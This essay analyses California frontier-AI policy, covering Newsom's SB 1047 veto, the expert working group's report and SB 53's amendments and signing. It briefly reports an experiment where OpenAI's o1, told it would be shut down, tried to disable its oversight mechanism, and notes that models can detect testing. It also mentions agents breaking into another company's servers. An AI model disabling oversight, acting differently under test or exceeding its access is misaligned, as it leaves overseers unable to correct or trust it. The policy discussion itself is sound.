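OpenAI's own examples of federal progress support this reply. The company named three bills in Congress, on the federal AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or keep it secure. President Biden's executive order went further, but a later president could revoke it.

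### The veto message

Newsom received the bill on September 9. At a technology conference that month, he said it had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted regulation to support risk-taking but not recklessness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He vetoed it on September 29, one day before the deadline. His veto message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024) gives several reasons, most of them about which AI systems the bill covered.

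Newsom asked whether a law should select models by the computing they require or by the risks they pose. SB 1047 used both. Compute and cost would have determined which developers had to assess their models, and the assessed risk would have determined what safeguards a model needed and whether the developer could release it. A large model found to be harmless would still have required a protocol and annual audits, but not the safeguards required for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

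Newsom feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security about AI, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Any partial safety law could have this effect, which is a reason to explain the law's limits or pass other laws alongside it. Newsom offered no evidence that people would become less careful.

Newsom warned that small, specialized models might become as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He had identified a real gap, because the bill's $100 million minimum meant that a cheap model could never have become a covered model on its own. The March version, which also used performance as a criterion, might have covered an efficient general-purpose model, though perhaps not a small one built only to design viruses.

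Newsom criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a "high-risk environment", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This repeated the argument that regulation should focus on how AI is used. That argument fits some AI risks well, because software that screens job applicants, for example, can discriminate even if it cost very little to train.

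Regulating AI by where it is deployed is poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse. A public chatbot is not an obvious high-risk environment, yet someone could ask one for help with a weapon. Someone who steals a model's weights can also use them for purposes the developer never intended. Under the bill, a developer would have had the same duties whether customers used its model for recipes or for chemistry. A shop that only used the model for its customer service page would have had no duties as a developer.

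Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which presumably means measuring what models can do and how fast that is changing. He cited guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk studies his own agencies were carrying out. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable, since the tests available in 2024 could not reliably show how close a model was to enabling a catastrophe. Lofgren had made the same point about standards and benchmarks. But a government cannot count catastrophes that have not yet happened, and Newsom did not specify what evidence would be enough. His veto also prevented SB 1047's testing and record-keeping requirements from producing some of that evidence.

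### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that the state should put safeguards in place, and that consequences for "bad actors" must be severe, clear and enforceable. He did not explain whether "bad actors" included careless developers or meant only criminals who misuse developers' models, which is how the Chamber used the phrase.

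He also rejected the main argument from OpenAI and the House members, that California should not regulate AI on its own. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and that the state had a role in managing risks to national security.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote nothing specific about several of the opponents' other favorite arguments, which concerned open-weight models, liability for users' conduct, shutdowns and audits. Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Such concerns may have influenced him, but his stated reasons gave Wiener little idea which duties a second bill would have to drop.

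### Too little and too much

Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The Chamber had also called the bill both too broad and too narrow.

Newsom's two claims are consistent if training compute is a poor guide to danger, because a compute threshold would then burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

Each possible remedy had a drawback. Lowering the threshold would cover more small models, but it would also impose the bill's duties on the start-ups and universities that opponents wanted to protect. Selecting models by their measured capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would require reliable tests, which opponents themselves said did not yet exist. Regulating uses would not cover stolen models or people who hide their intentions. Anyone who held all of these objections would have had trouble accepting any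 law on catastrophic risk in 2024.

The Chamber's position was less consistent than Newsom's. It said that the threats were not imminent and that the technology did not exist, but it also faulted the bill for leaving cheaper models unregulated when they could cause critical harms. Newsom avoided that contradiction by accepting that the danger was real. His demands for speed and for evidence are also compatible if someone gathers the evidence quickly.

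### The expert group and the other AI bills

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop workable safeguards, starting with an analysis of what AI models can do and what risks they pose. California Compute names Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, among these experts. He also promised to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

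Newsom wrote that he had signed, in the previous 30 days, more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. Tony Samp, the head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, counted 17 and told Roll Call that they addressed concerns such as deepfakes, data transparency and the labeling of AI-generated content. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend SB 1047, and that he looked forward to working with the expert group the following year.

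## The working group's report

Newsom asked three people to lead the expert group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025). The group's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Ion Stoica, who had signed the open letter asking for a veto.

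*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024) describes the leaders' task. They were to focus on frontier models and where these were heading, to help policymakers define "practical guardrails" that left room for innovation. The members acted as independent scholars and did not speak for their institutions.

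### From the draft to the final version

The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and took comments until April 8. It received more than 60 submissions, with academics, businesses and nonprofits each sending at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed on June 17.

The group's most important addition in June was its statement that evidence had grown since March that models would help novices obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people would lose control of AI systems. The draft had described an "inconclusive level of evidence" that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). The group kept that phrase in the June version.

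Most of the new evidence on weapons concerned biology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons and use them. The group also noted that Claude Opus 4 could help users find sources of nuclear-grade uranium, but gave no example specific to chemical weapons.

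None of this evidence showed that anyone had built a weapon with a model's help, and answering questions about viruses is easier than growing them in a laboratory. California also relied on reports that companies had chosen to publish for most of its evidence about these risks. Wiener's office later quoted the group's finding in a press release for SB 53.

Other changes were smaller. The group reworded the draft's warning about "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" to refer to "those whose analysis points to" such risks. It also wrote more about how state and federal rules interact, and about the risks of models that companies use internally.

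### The evidence dilemma

The group's central problem was how to make policy while the evidence was still incomplete. It called this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts led by Bengio. If a government acts early, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary, and bad rules can be hard to remove once companies and agencies have adapted to them. If it waits for proof, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave no time to prepare.

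The experts whose work the group used considered the evidence clear for some harms, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, but only partial for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They disagreed widely about how urgent the problem was. Some thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

The group proposed starting with policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules, outside testing and incident reports. This is a sensible response to the dilemma, because a badly designed disclosure rule wastes some staff time, while a badly designed ban could keep a useful model off the market. But it does not fully resolve it, because gathering information reduces the risk only if someone acts on it in time, and the group did not specify what findings should lead to stricter rules.

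The group also took a broad view of what counts as evidence. The science of testing AI models is too immature for anything like the randomized trials that medicine can often rely on, so the group accepted computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without watching one explode. This approach answered Newsom's demand for empirical regulation without requiring the state to wait for a disaster.

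The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. For much the same reason, SB 1047 had excluded harm from information readily available elsewhere.

### Lessons from other industries

Much of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* consists of historical cases. The group chose moments when different regulation might have changed the outcome.

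The group drew lessons from the early internet, which engineers built for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant only to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became much harder to fix once the network was commercial. The group concluded that governments should get safety built into a technology's design early, and that courts will make the rules case by case if legislators do nothing.

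The case also supports the opposite worry, since mistakes in an early law may last as long as mistakes in an early design. The group guarded against this mainly by recommending rules that officials could easily revise.

**Tobacco.** By the 1950s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt and lobbied for a mild warning label. The first federal rule, which took effect in 1966, required only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' research, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks. It also wanted outsiders to check companies' claims, because the tobacco industry had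 distorted evidence that was already public.

**Fossil fuels.** A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly dismissed such projections as speculative. The group argued that independent assessment would have given governments the same information much sooner, and that good simulations can justify action before harm occurs.

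The comparison with climate science is only partly helpful. ExxonMobil's researchers could calculate warming from well-understood physics, but AI researchers have no comparably tested way to predict what a new model will be able to do.

Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, because AI developers already publish safety policies and test results. The group wrote that it did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives as those industries. It added that it was too early to know whether AI companies' public promises would lead to real accountability.

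The group used the shorter examples of pesticides, building codes and seat belts to show that regulation can improve safety without ruining a product. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the auto industry's opposition. Belts now save about 8,900 American lives a year, and cars still get people where they want to go. The group acknowledged that AI is different, because people can't avoid its effects on society through personal precautions alone.

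These examples support stricter rules than the group proposed. Regulators study a pesticide's toxicity and fine people who use it illegally, and builders must follow exact measurements for stairs and guardrails. The group's recommendations for AI are mainly about gathering and checking information.

### Disclosure

To decide what developers should disclose, the group looked for the subjects on which developers were most secretive. It used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 developers on how much they tell the public. Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's two lead writers, had worked on the index.

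| Subject | What the group wanted the public to know | Average score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where developers get it, for example from websites, licenses or paid workers | 32% |
| Safety practices | What risks a model poses and what the developer does about them | 47% for risks, 31% for precautions |
| Security | How developers keep thieves and their own staff from taking unreleased weights | The group gave no score |
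| Tests before release | What the developer and outsiders tested, and how much time, access and independence the outsiders had | The group gave no score |
| Effects after release | How people use models across the economy | 15% |

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know their own models best, so the state should draw on what they say, but others must be able to check it. The group usually preferred publication to confidential reports because journalists, researchers and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. It made exceptions for sensitive commercial information, which companies could give to the government alone, and for specific security flaws, which they should make public only after the people who can fix them have been told.

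The group expected all this to cost companies little, since they already produce much of the information for internal use and competitors know some of it. This is plausible for a summary of safety tests, but the group did not estimate the cost.

In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned that vague requirements would lead to token disclosures. CDT (2025) wanted companies to disclose enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, because a company that merely calls a model's risk "medium" gives other scientists nothing to check. It also suggested regular updates, because many small changes to a model can add up to a large one. The working group did not adopt a timetable for updates.

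CDT also raised the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In response, the working group added that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not "unduly burdensome". A rule requiring companies to list the tests they have completed would probably qualify. A company's opinion on whether its model could help cause a catastrophe may be the most useful thing for the public to know, but a rule requiring companies to disclose it is more open to challenge.

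### Outside evaluators

The group wanted people with no commercial ties to a developer to test that developer's models. Thousands of researchers are willing to do this, far more than any company employs. Their varied backgrounds help them find problems that a company's staff would overlook. But developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or be sued.

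The group therefore recommended a safe harbor to legally protect researchers who test models in good faith, like the one for people who look for flaws in computer security. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for this in March 2024. The group also wanted a system for passing on evaluators' findings, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

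Encode (2025), the advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, welcomed the draft for including key provisions of the bill on audits and whistleblowers. On audits, however, the draft resembled the bill only to a limited extent. SB 1047 made outside audits mandatory, while the working group's most concrete proposal was a safe harbor for outsiders who chose to test a model. The safe harbor would not give them access to models that developers had not released.

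CDT identified this gap in April and asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified outsiders access before release. In the final version, the group wanted developers to disclose how much access they gave but did not propose that the state require them to give any.

### Whistleblowers

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. The group pointed out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported this might have no protection. It suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. It also saw a case for covering contractors, but noted that companies would have to pay for additional reporting channels.

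In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, urged a firmer position. They argued that the law should protect people who reveal risks to public safety even if nobody has violated a law or a company policy. California already protected employees who report illegal conduct, they noted, so another law limited to that would add little. SB 1047 had taken the broader approach. The working group presented that approach only as an option, and did not address how to enforce the protections or deal with contracts that require employees to keep quiet.

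### Reports of adverse events

An adverse event reporting system collects accounts of harm and malfunctions so that the government and industry can learn from them. NASA, for example, runs a confidential system for reports on aviation safety. The group recommended a reporting system for AI that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The agency in charge would pass reports to other agencies with relevant expertise, which could often act under laws they already enforced.

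The group advised starting with a short, precise list of reportable harms, because agencies in other fields had received so many reports that they struggled to find the important ones. Officials could expand the list as they learned more. Several commenters complained that the group had not defined terms such as "incident" and "harm". The final version still contains no list that legislators could copy into a bill.

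The proposed system would mainly cover events after a model's release, whereas SB 1047's duty to report incidents had also applied to unreleased models. The group also suggested that developers might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model sufficiently and publishing a summary of the results. This exemption is a weak point in the proposal. The group itself cited research showing that models can often detect testing, so a model might pass its tests and still cause harm after release.

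Even mandatory reporting systems miss many events. For example, the group found evidence that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines. It suggested that legal protections for those who report could help. The government would also need staff to investigate the reports. A federal agency had estimated that its own system for cyberattack reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though that system covers far more companies and incidents than one for frontier AI would.

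### Choosing a threshold

The group considered four ways to decide who a law should cover: by the size of the company, the cost of a model, its measured capabilities, or its effects on society, gauged, for example, by its number of users. It recommended choosing whichever best matches the law's purpose. Legislators who want to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or low revenue, and those worried about misuse could look at how well a model performs on tests of dangerous skills.

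The choice is harder because a company can estimate compute before training but learns a model's capabilities only afterward and its number of users only after release. Citing experience with AI rules in New York, the group also warned that a law may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

The group advised against relying on ordinary measures of company size. A small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

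The group concluded that legislators should not use training compute thresholds alone, and that they may work best as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which a training compute threshold does not count. Training compute also does not measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

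Commenters disagreed about compute thresholds. Some wanted the group to reject them more firmly, and it strengthened its criticism in the final version. Arnold and colleagues called compute an "excellent initial filter", provided that a competent body kept the definition up to date and combined it with other criteria, such as tests of capabilities.

Newsom's veto message had criticized compute as a criterion on similar grounds, but he used its weaknesses to justify rejecting SB 1047, while the group wanted to add other criteria. The group agreed with him that it matters how people use AI, but thought tests of what a model can do were more promising for addressing deliberate misuse.

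Those tests were not ready in June 2025, and the group acknowledged that it was unclear which ones officials could trust. Until better tests exist, a legislature that wants to impose duties before training has few practical alternatives to a compute threshold. The group's advice is closer to SB 1047 than the veto suggests, because the bill also paired a compute threshold with an assessment of each model's risks.

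### Liability, shutdown and licensing

The group endorsed no bill and recommended none of SB 1047's strictest requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed no duty of care for developers and no new right to sue them. It discussed lawsuits mainly as an expensive consequence of secrecy, and suggested that companies with good, independently checked safety practices would face fewer of them. It also mentioned insurance as a way to make companies take account of the harm they might cause.

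Arnold and colleagues replied that insurance should supplement clear liability rather than replace it. They also warned against limiting developers' liability through safe harbors while nobody knew how large the risks were or how to prevent them. In the final version of its report, the working group clarified that its safe harbor would protect outside researchers, not AI companies.

The report mentions shutdown only when describing an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases. The group cited this as a reason for oversight, but did not recommend that developers be able to shut their models down, or that they obtain a license or state approval before training or releasing a model.

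The group did not argue against any of these measures either, so its report isn't evidence that they would fail. But the omissions mattered politically. MultiState suggested in March that the draft might show the "ceiling" of what Newsom would sign. A legislator could now cite the governor's own experts in support of a disclosure rule, but not a shutdown rule.

The group also left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers. It described the benefits and dangers of open-weight models but did not recommend special rules for them.

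### Reactions

Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) found that supporters of regulation were divided over the draft. Some welcomed its proposals for outside assessment, while others wanted tougher rules. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters (2025) that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. He feared that this would slow bills on already documented harms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted the group to specify what companies should do.

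Stein's criticism was partly unfair, because the group wanted new disclosure rules and warned that the opportunity to act might not last. But he and Kokotajlo were right that the group offered legislators little they could turn directly into law. In June the group added detail but kept to general principles. It wrote that it still disagreed with many of its critics.

Several technology companies and opponents of SB 1047 reacted warmly to the draft. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who had welcomed the bill's veto, called it a "promising step", SiliconANGLE reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the draft's attention to existing law, which it thought would help the state avoid duplicate rules. Anthropic supported requiring companies to have a safety policy and publish it along with their tests, as long as the rules were "light-touch".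 Some anonymous commenters were more skeptical. They raised concerns about the cost of disclosure, and a few doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI.

Newsom thanked the group when it published the final version and contrasted California's approach with President Trump's dismantling of public safety laws, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). He did not commit to signing a bill. Wiener had praised the draft in March for balancing safeguards with innovation, and told CalMatters that his office was already considering which recommendations to put into SB 53.

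## How SB 53 was written and amended in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, as a single sentence. The introduced text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only declares an intent to establish safeguards for frontier models and to help the state use AI, possibly drawing on the working group's findings. Legislators often file a placeholder like this to meet the deadline for new bills and add the contents later.

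On February 27 Wiener replaced the sentence with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had supported even while opposing that bill. Under the March version, people who worked with certain large models could report "critical risks" without retaliation, and developers had to give them a way to report anonymously, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

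Three Senate committees approved the bill without a dissenting vote, and one recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of bills not expected to need debate. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that point the bill did not require anyone to publish anything about safety or to report incidents.

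### The expansion in July

Soon after the working group released its final report in June, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to a Politico story cited in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. On July 1 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation that would have made a larger state bill pointless.

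A week later Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. He announced the change on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, crediting the working group's recommendations and calling the bill "a work in progress".

The new text applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer had to publish and carry out a "safety and security protocol" describing "in specific detail" how it tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. SB 1047 had used the same name for its protocol. The developer also had to publish a transparency report with each new model, publish its assessments of the risks from models it used internally, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The whistleblower protections now covered reports that a developer had broken these rules. Wiener left the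 penalty amount blank.

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the July amendments as a way of writing the working group's recommendations into law. The Secure AI Project and its allies made the same argument at length in a letter reproduced in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July 16 hearing. They matched each main part of the bill to a passage in the working group's report. The incident system, for example, combined mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the working group had advised.

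They also argued that the bill required little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily. If so, it would change little at companies that kept their promises, but it would be useful for holding companies to those promises once competition gave them a reason to break them.

### Stricter rules from the privacy committee

At the July 16 hearing, Wiener accepted committee amendments, most of which made the bill stricter. The committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The alternative threshold, more than $1 billion in damage, stayed the same.

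The amended bill required developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them and explain what they would do when a model reached one. Developers also had to tell the Attorney General the first time that happened. The committee's staff pointed out that OpenAI and Google already used such thresholds in their own safety documents, and that outsiders could test models against them. Staff also doubted that the Attorney General could respond fast enough to an emergency, so the committee added a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an incident that threatened death or serious injury. Another amendment made developers disclose whether they could shut their models down.

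The committee also brought back outside audits, starting in 2030. Staff compared a company that assesses its own safety to a student who grades their own exam. They acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, but thought four years would be enough for an industry to develop. Auditors would have a narrower task than under SB 1047. They would check whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that.

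The committee replaced the bill's blank penalty amount with a scale. A developer that unknowingly broke a rule without endangering anyone, for example by publishing a document late, would face a penalty of at most $10,000. It would face none for a first violation if it fixed the problem within 30 days of a warning. The maximum was $1 million for knowingly creating a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and $10 million for doing so again.

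One amendment clearly narrowed the bill by adding a requirement that a covered developer have annual revenue above $100 million. The committee took that figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on July 7. Staff wanted to spare start-ups. A start-up with rich investors and no customers might have been able to afford a training run at the compute threshold, though few small companies could. In adding the revenue test, the committee went against the working group's advice on measures of company size.

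### The September rewrite

Wiener amended the bill on September 2 and again on September 5, a week before the final votes. The table draws on the two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to compare the committee's July version with the final text.

| Subject | July version | September 5 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, including affiliates | Mostly narrower |
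| Developers with less revenue | No duties | A basic transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Wider |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, unless it explained why some posed no serious risk | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Narrower |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Narrower |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Weaker |
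| Assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to Cal OES | Less public |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Narrower |

The September version of SB 53 raised the revenue threshold but also extended some duties to smaller developers. A developer with $50 million in revenue, which had no duties under the July version however powerful its model, now had to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalties applied only to large frontier developers, so the state had little means of enforcing these duties on smaller ones.

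In September Wiener replaced the bill's scale of penalties with a single maximum of $1 million and let the courts set each penalty according to the violation's severity. This lowered the maximum only for repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous, which had carried penalties of up to $10 million. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For a harmless mistake, the theoretical maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million. Wiener also removed the 30-day grace period.

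The safety and security protocol became the frontier AI framework. The protocol had to describe a developer's methods "in specific detail", but the framework only had to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, which leaves room for vague answers. Wiener also added requirements that the developer review the framework every year, explain how it took account of national and international standards, and describe the internal governance that would make sure staff followed it. The new text also explicitly required the developer to comply with its framework.

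**Incidents.** The July version had five kinds of critical safety incident, and Wiener narrowed or removed four of them:

- Theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, now counted only if it led to death or bodily injury.
- Loss of control of a model no longer counted if it damaged only property.
- A model's deception of its developer counted only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.
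- Reaching a capability threshold for the first time no longer counted at all.

The remaining kind of reportable incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialized, stayed on the list. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to tell the state until someone was hurt, which might not happen for months. The limit on reporting loss of control became important in July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's servers.

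Developers would now report incidents to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. Under the earlier plan, the Department of Justice had expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

In July, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covered harm from a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, the model had to carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight. If human hackers used a model's advice to cause $2 billion in damage, the July definition would have covered the attack, but the September definition generally would not. The September definition also required the harm to come from a single incident, not from a longer scheme.

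Wiener narrowed the definition to exclude risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price also no longer counted as property damage.

The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The final text instead has the California Department of Technology recommend new definitions every year, which only the Legislature can adopt. Wiener also added a provision barring cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

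### What companies and campaigners asked for

Many of the September changes matched requests from business groups. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", to counting a "scheme" as well as a single incident, and to the requirement for "specific detail". They thought publishing details of a company's security would help attackers. They also opposed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, and wanted the ban on false statements to apply only to intentional ones. Wiener changed all of these provisions, although for false statements he exempted only those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

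The Chamber had objected to calling contractors "employees", because this could cause confusion in other areas of employment law, and had suggested a new term that would cover both groups. Wiener went further than the Chamber had asked, and the final text left contractors out. It therefore does not protect an outside specialist whom a company hires to look for dangerous flaws in a model.

The Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, acknowledged the improvements in September but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also complained that the revenue threshold excluded small developers of dangerous models, such as DeepSeek.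 That complaint was only partly right after September 5, because small developers had some duties if they passed the compute threshold. A company that built a dangerous model with less computing power would still have no duties.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. In July it criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that SB 53 did not contain. SB 1047 had included one, and the association may have carried over its objections from that bill. Its stronger argument was that SB 53 did not define evasion of human control in technical terms. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether a model that ignored an instruction during a test had evaded control.

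Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, without the reservations of its 2024 letter about SB 1047. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said that it and several competitors already followed most of the required practices, but that without a law companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic stood to gain from a law that bound its rivals to practices it had already adopted, but this does not make its argument wrong. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had also given "technical assistance" with the bill.

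OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In an August letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. The final bill granted a small part of this request. It lets Cal OES accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but it gives no such status to the European code. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called the law "a positive step", as Lima-Strong reported.

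Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, saw some thoughtful provisions for start-ups in SB 53 but repeated the firm's 2024 objection to regulating how companies develop AI. He said such regulation could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest companies. There was less reason to expect this under SB 53 than under SB 1047, because SB 53 placed its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue and did not hold developers liable for what others did with their models.

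Supporters of SB 53 included labor unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also supported SB 1047, said the state had fewer legal requirements for AI companies than for sandwich shops. Wiener's office published his comment in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release urging Newsom to sign the bill. The release also stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI, one of the main disputes over SB 1047.

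### The votes and the signature

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the September text 12 to 1 on September 11, and the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day. The Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 on September 13. This time both houses exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but in practice Wiener still needed the governor's signature.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto SB 53. He signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Newsom (2025), in *SB 53 Signing Message*, told the Senate that the law would establish state oversight of advanced AI and strengthen California's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents. He added, in a passage GovTech quoted, that it would let the state act quickly to protect "public safety, cybersecurity and national security".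 This overstated the law's effect, since it gives the state more information but hardly any new power to intervene in an emergency.

Newsom also wrote, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", further action would be needed to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting rules, but he did not offer to give way to a weaker federal standard.

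Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with part of his SB 1047 veto message. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and for ignoring where and how people used them. SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which leaves out small, specialized models. It takes no account of where a model is used, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The two bills differed mainly in how much they required of the companies they covered, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than his veto message had indicated.

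### Expert compromise or weakened bill

*California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, called the rules among the strongest in the country. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Both descriptions can be true, because no other state had a comparable law in force in September 2025.

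Newsom and Wiener presented SB 53 as a balanced measure built on expert advice. The working group's three leaders were a little more reserved, saying in a joint statement released by the governor's office that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

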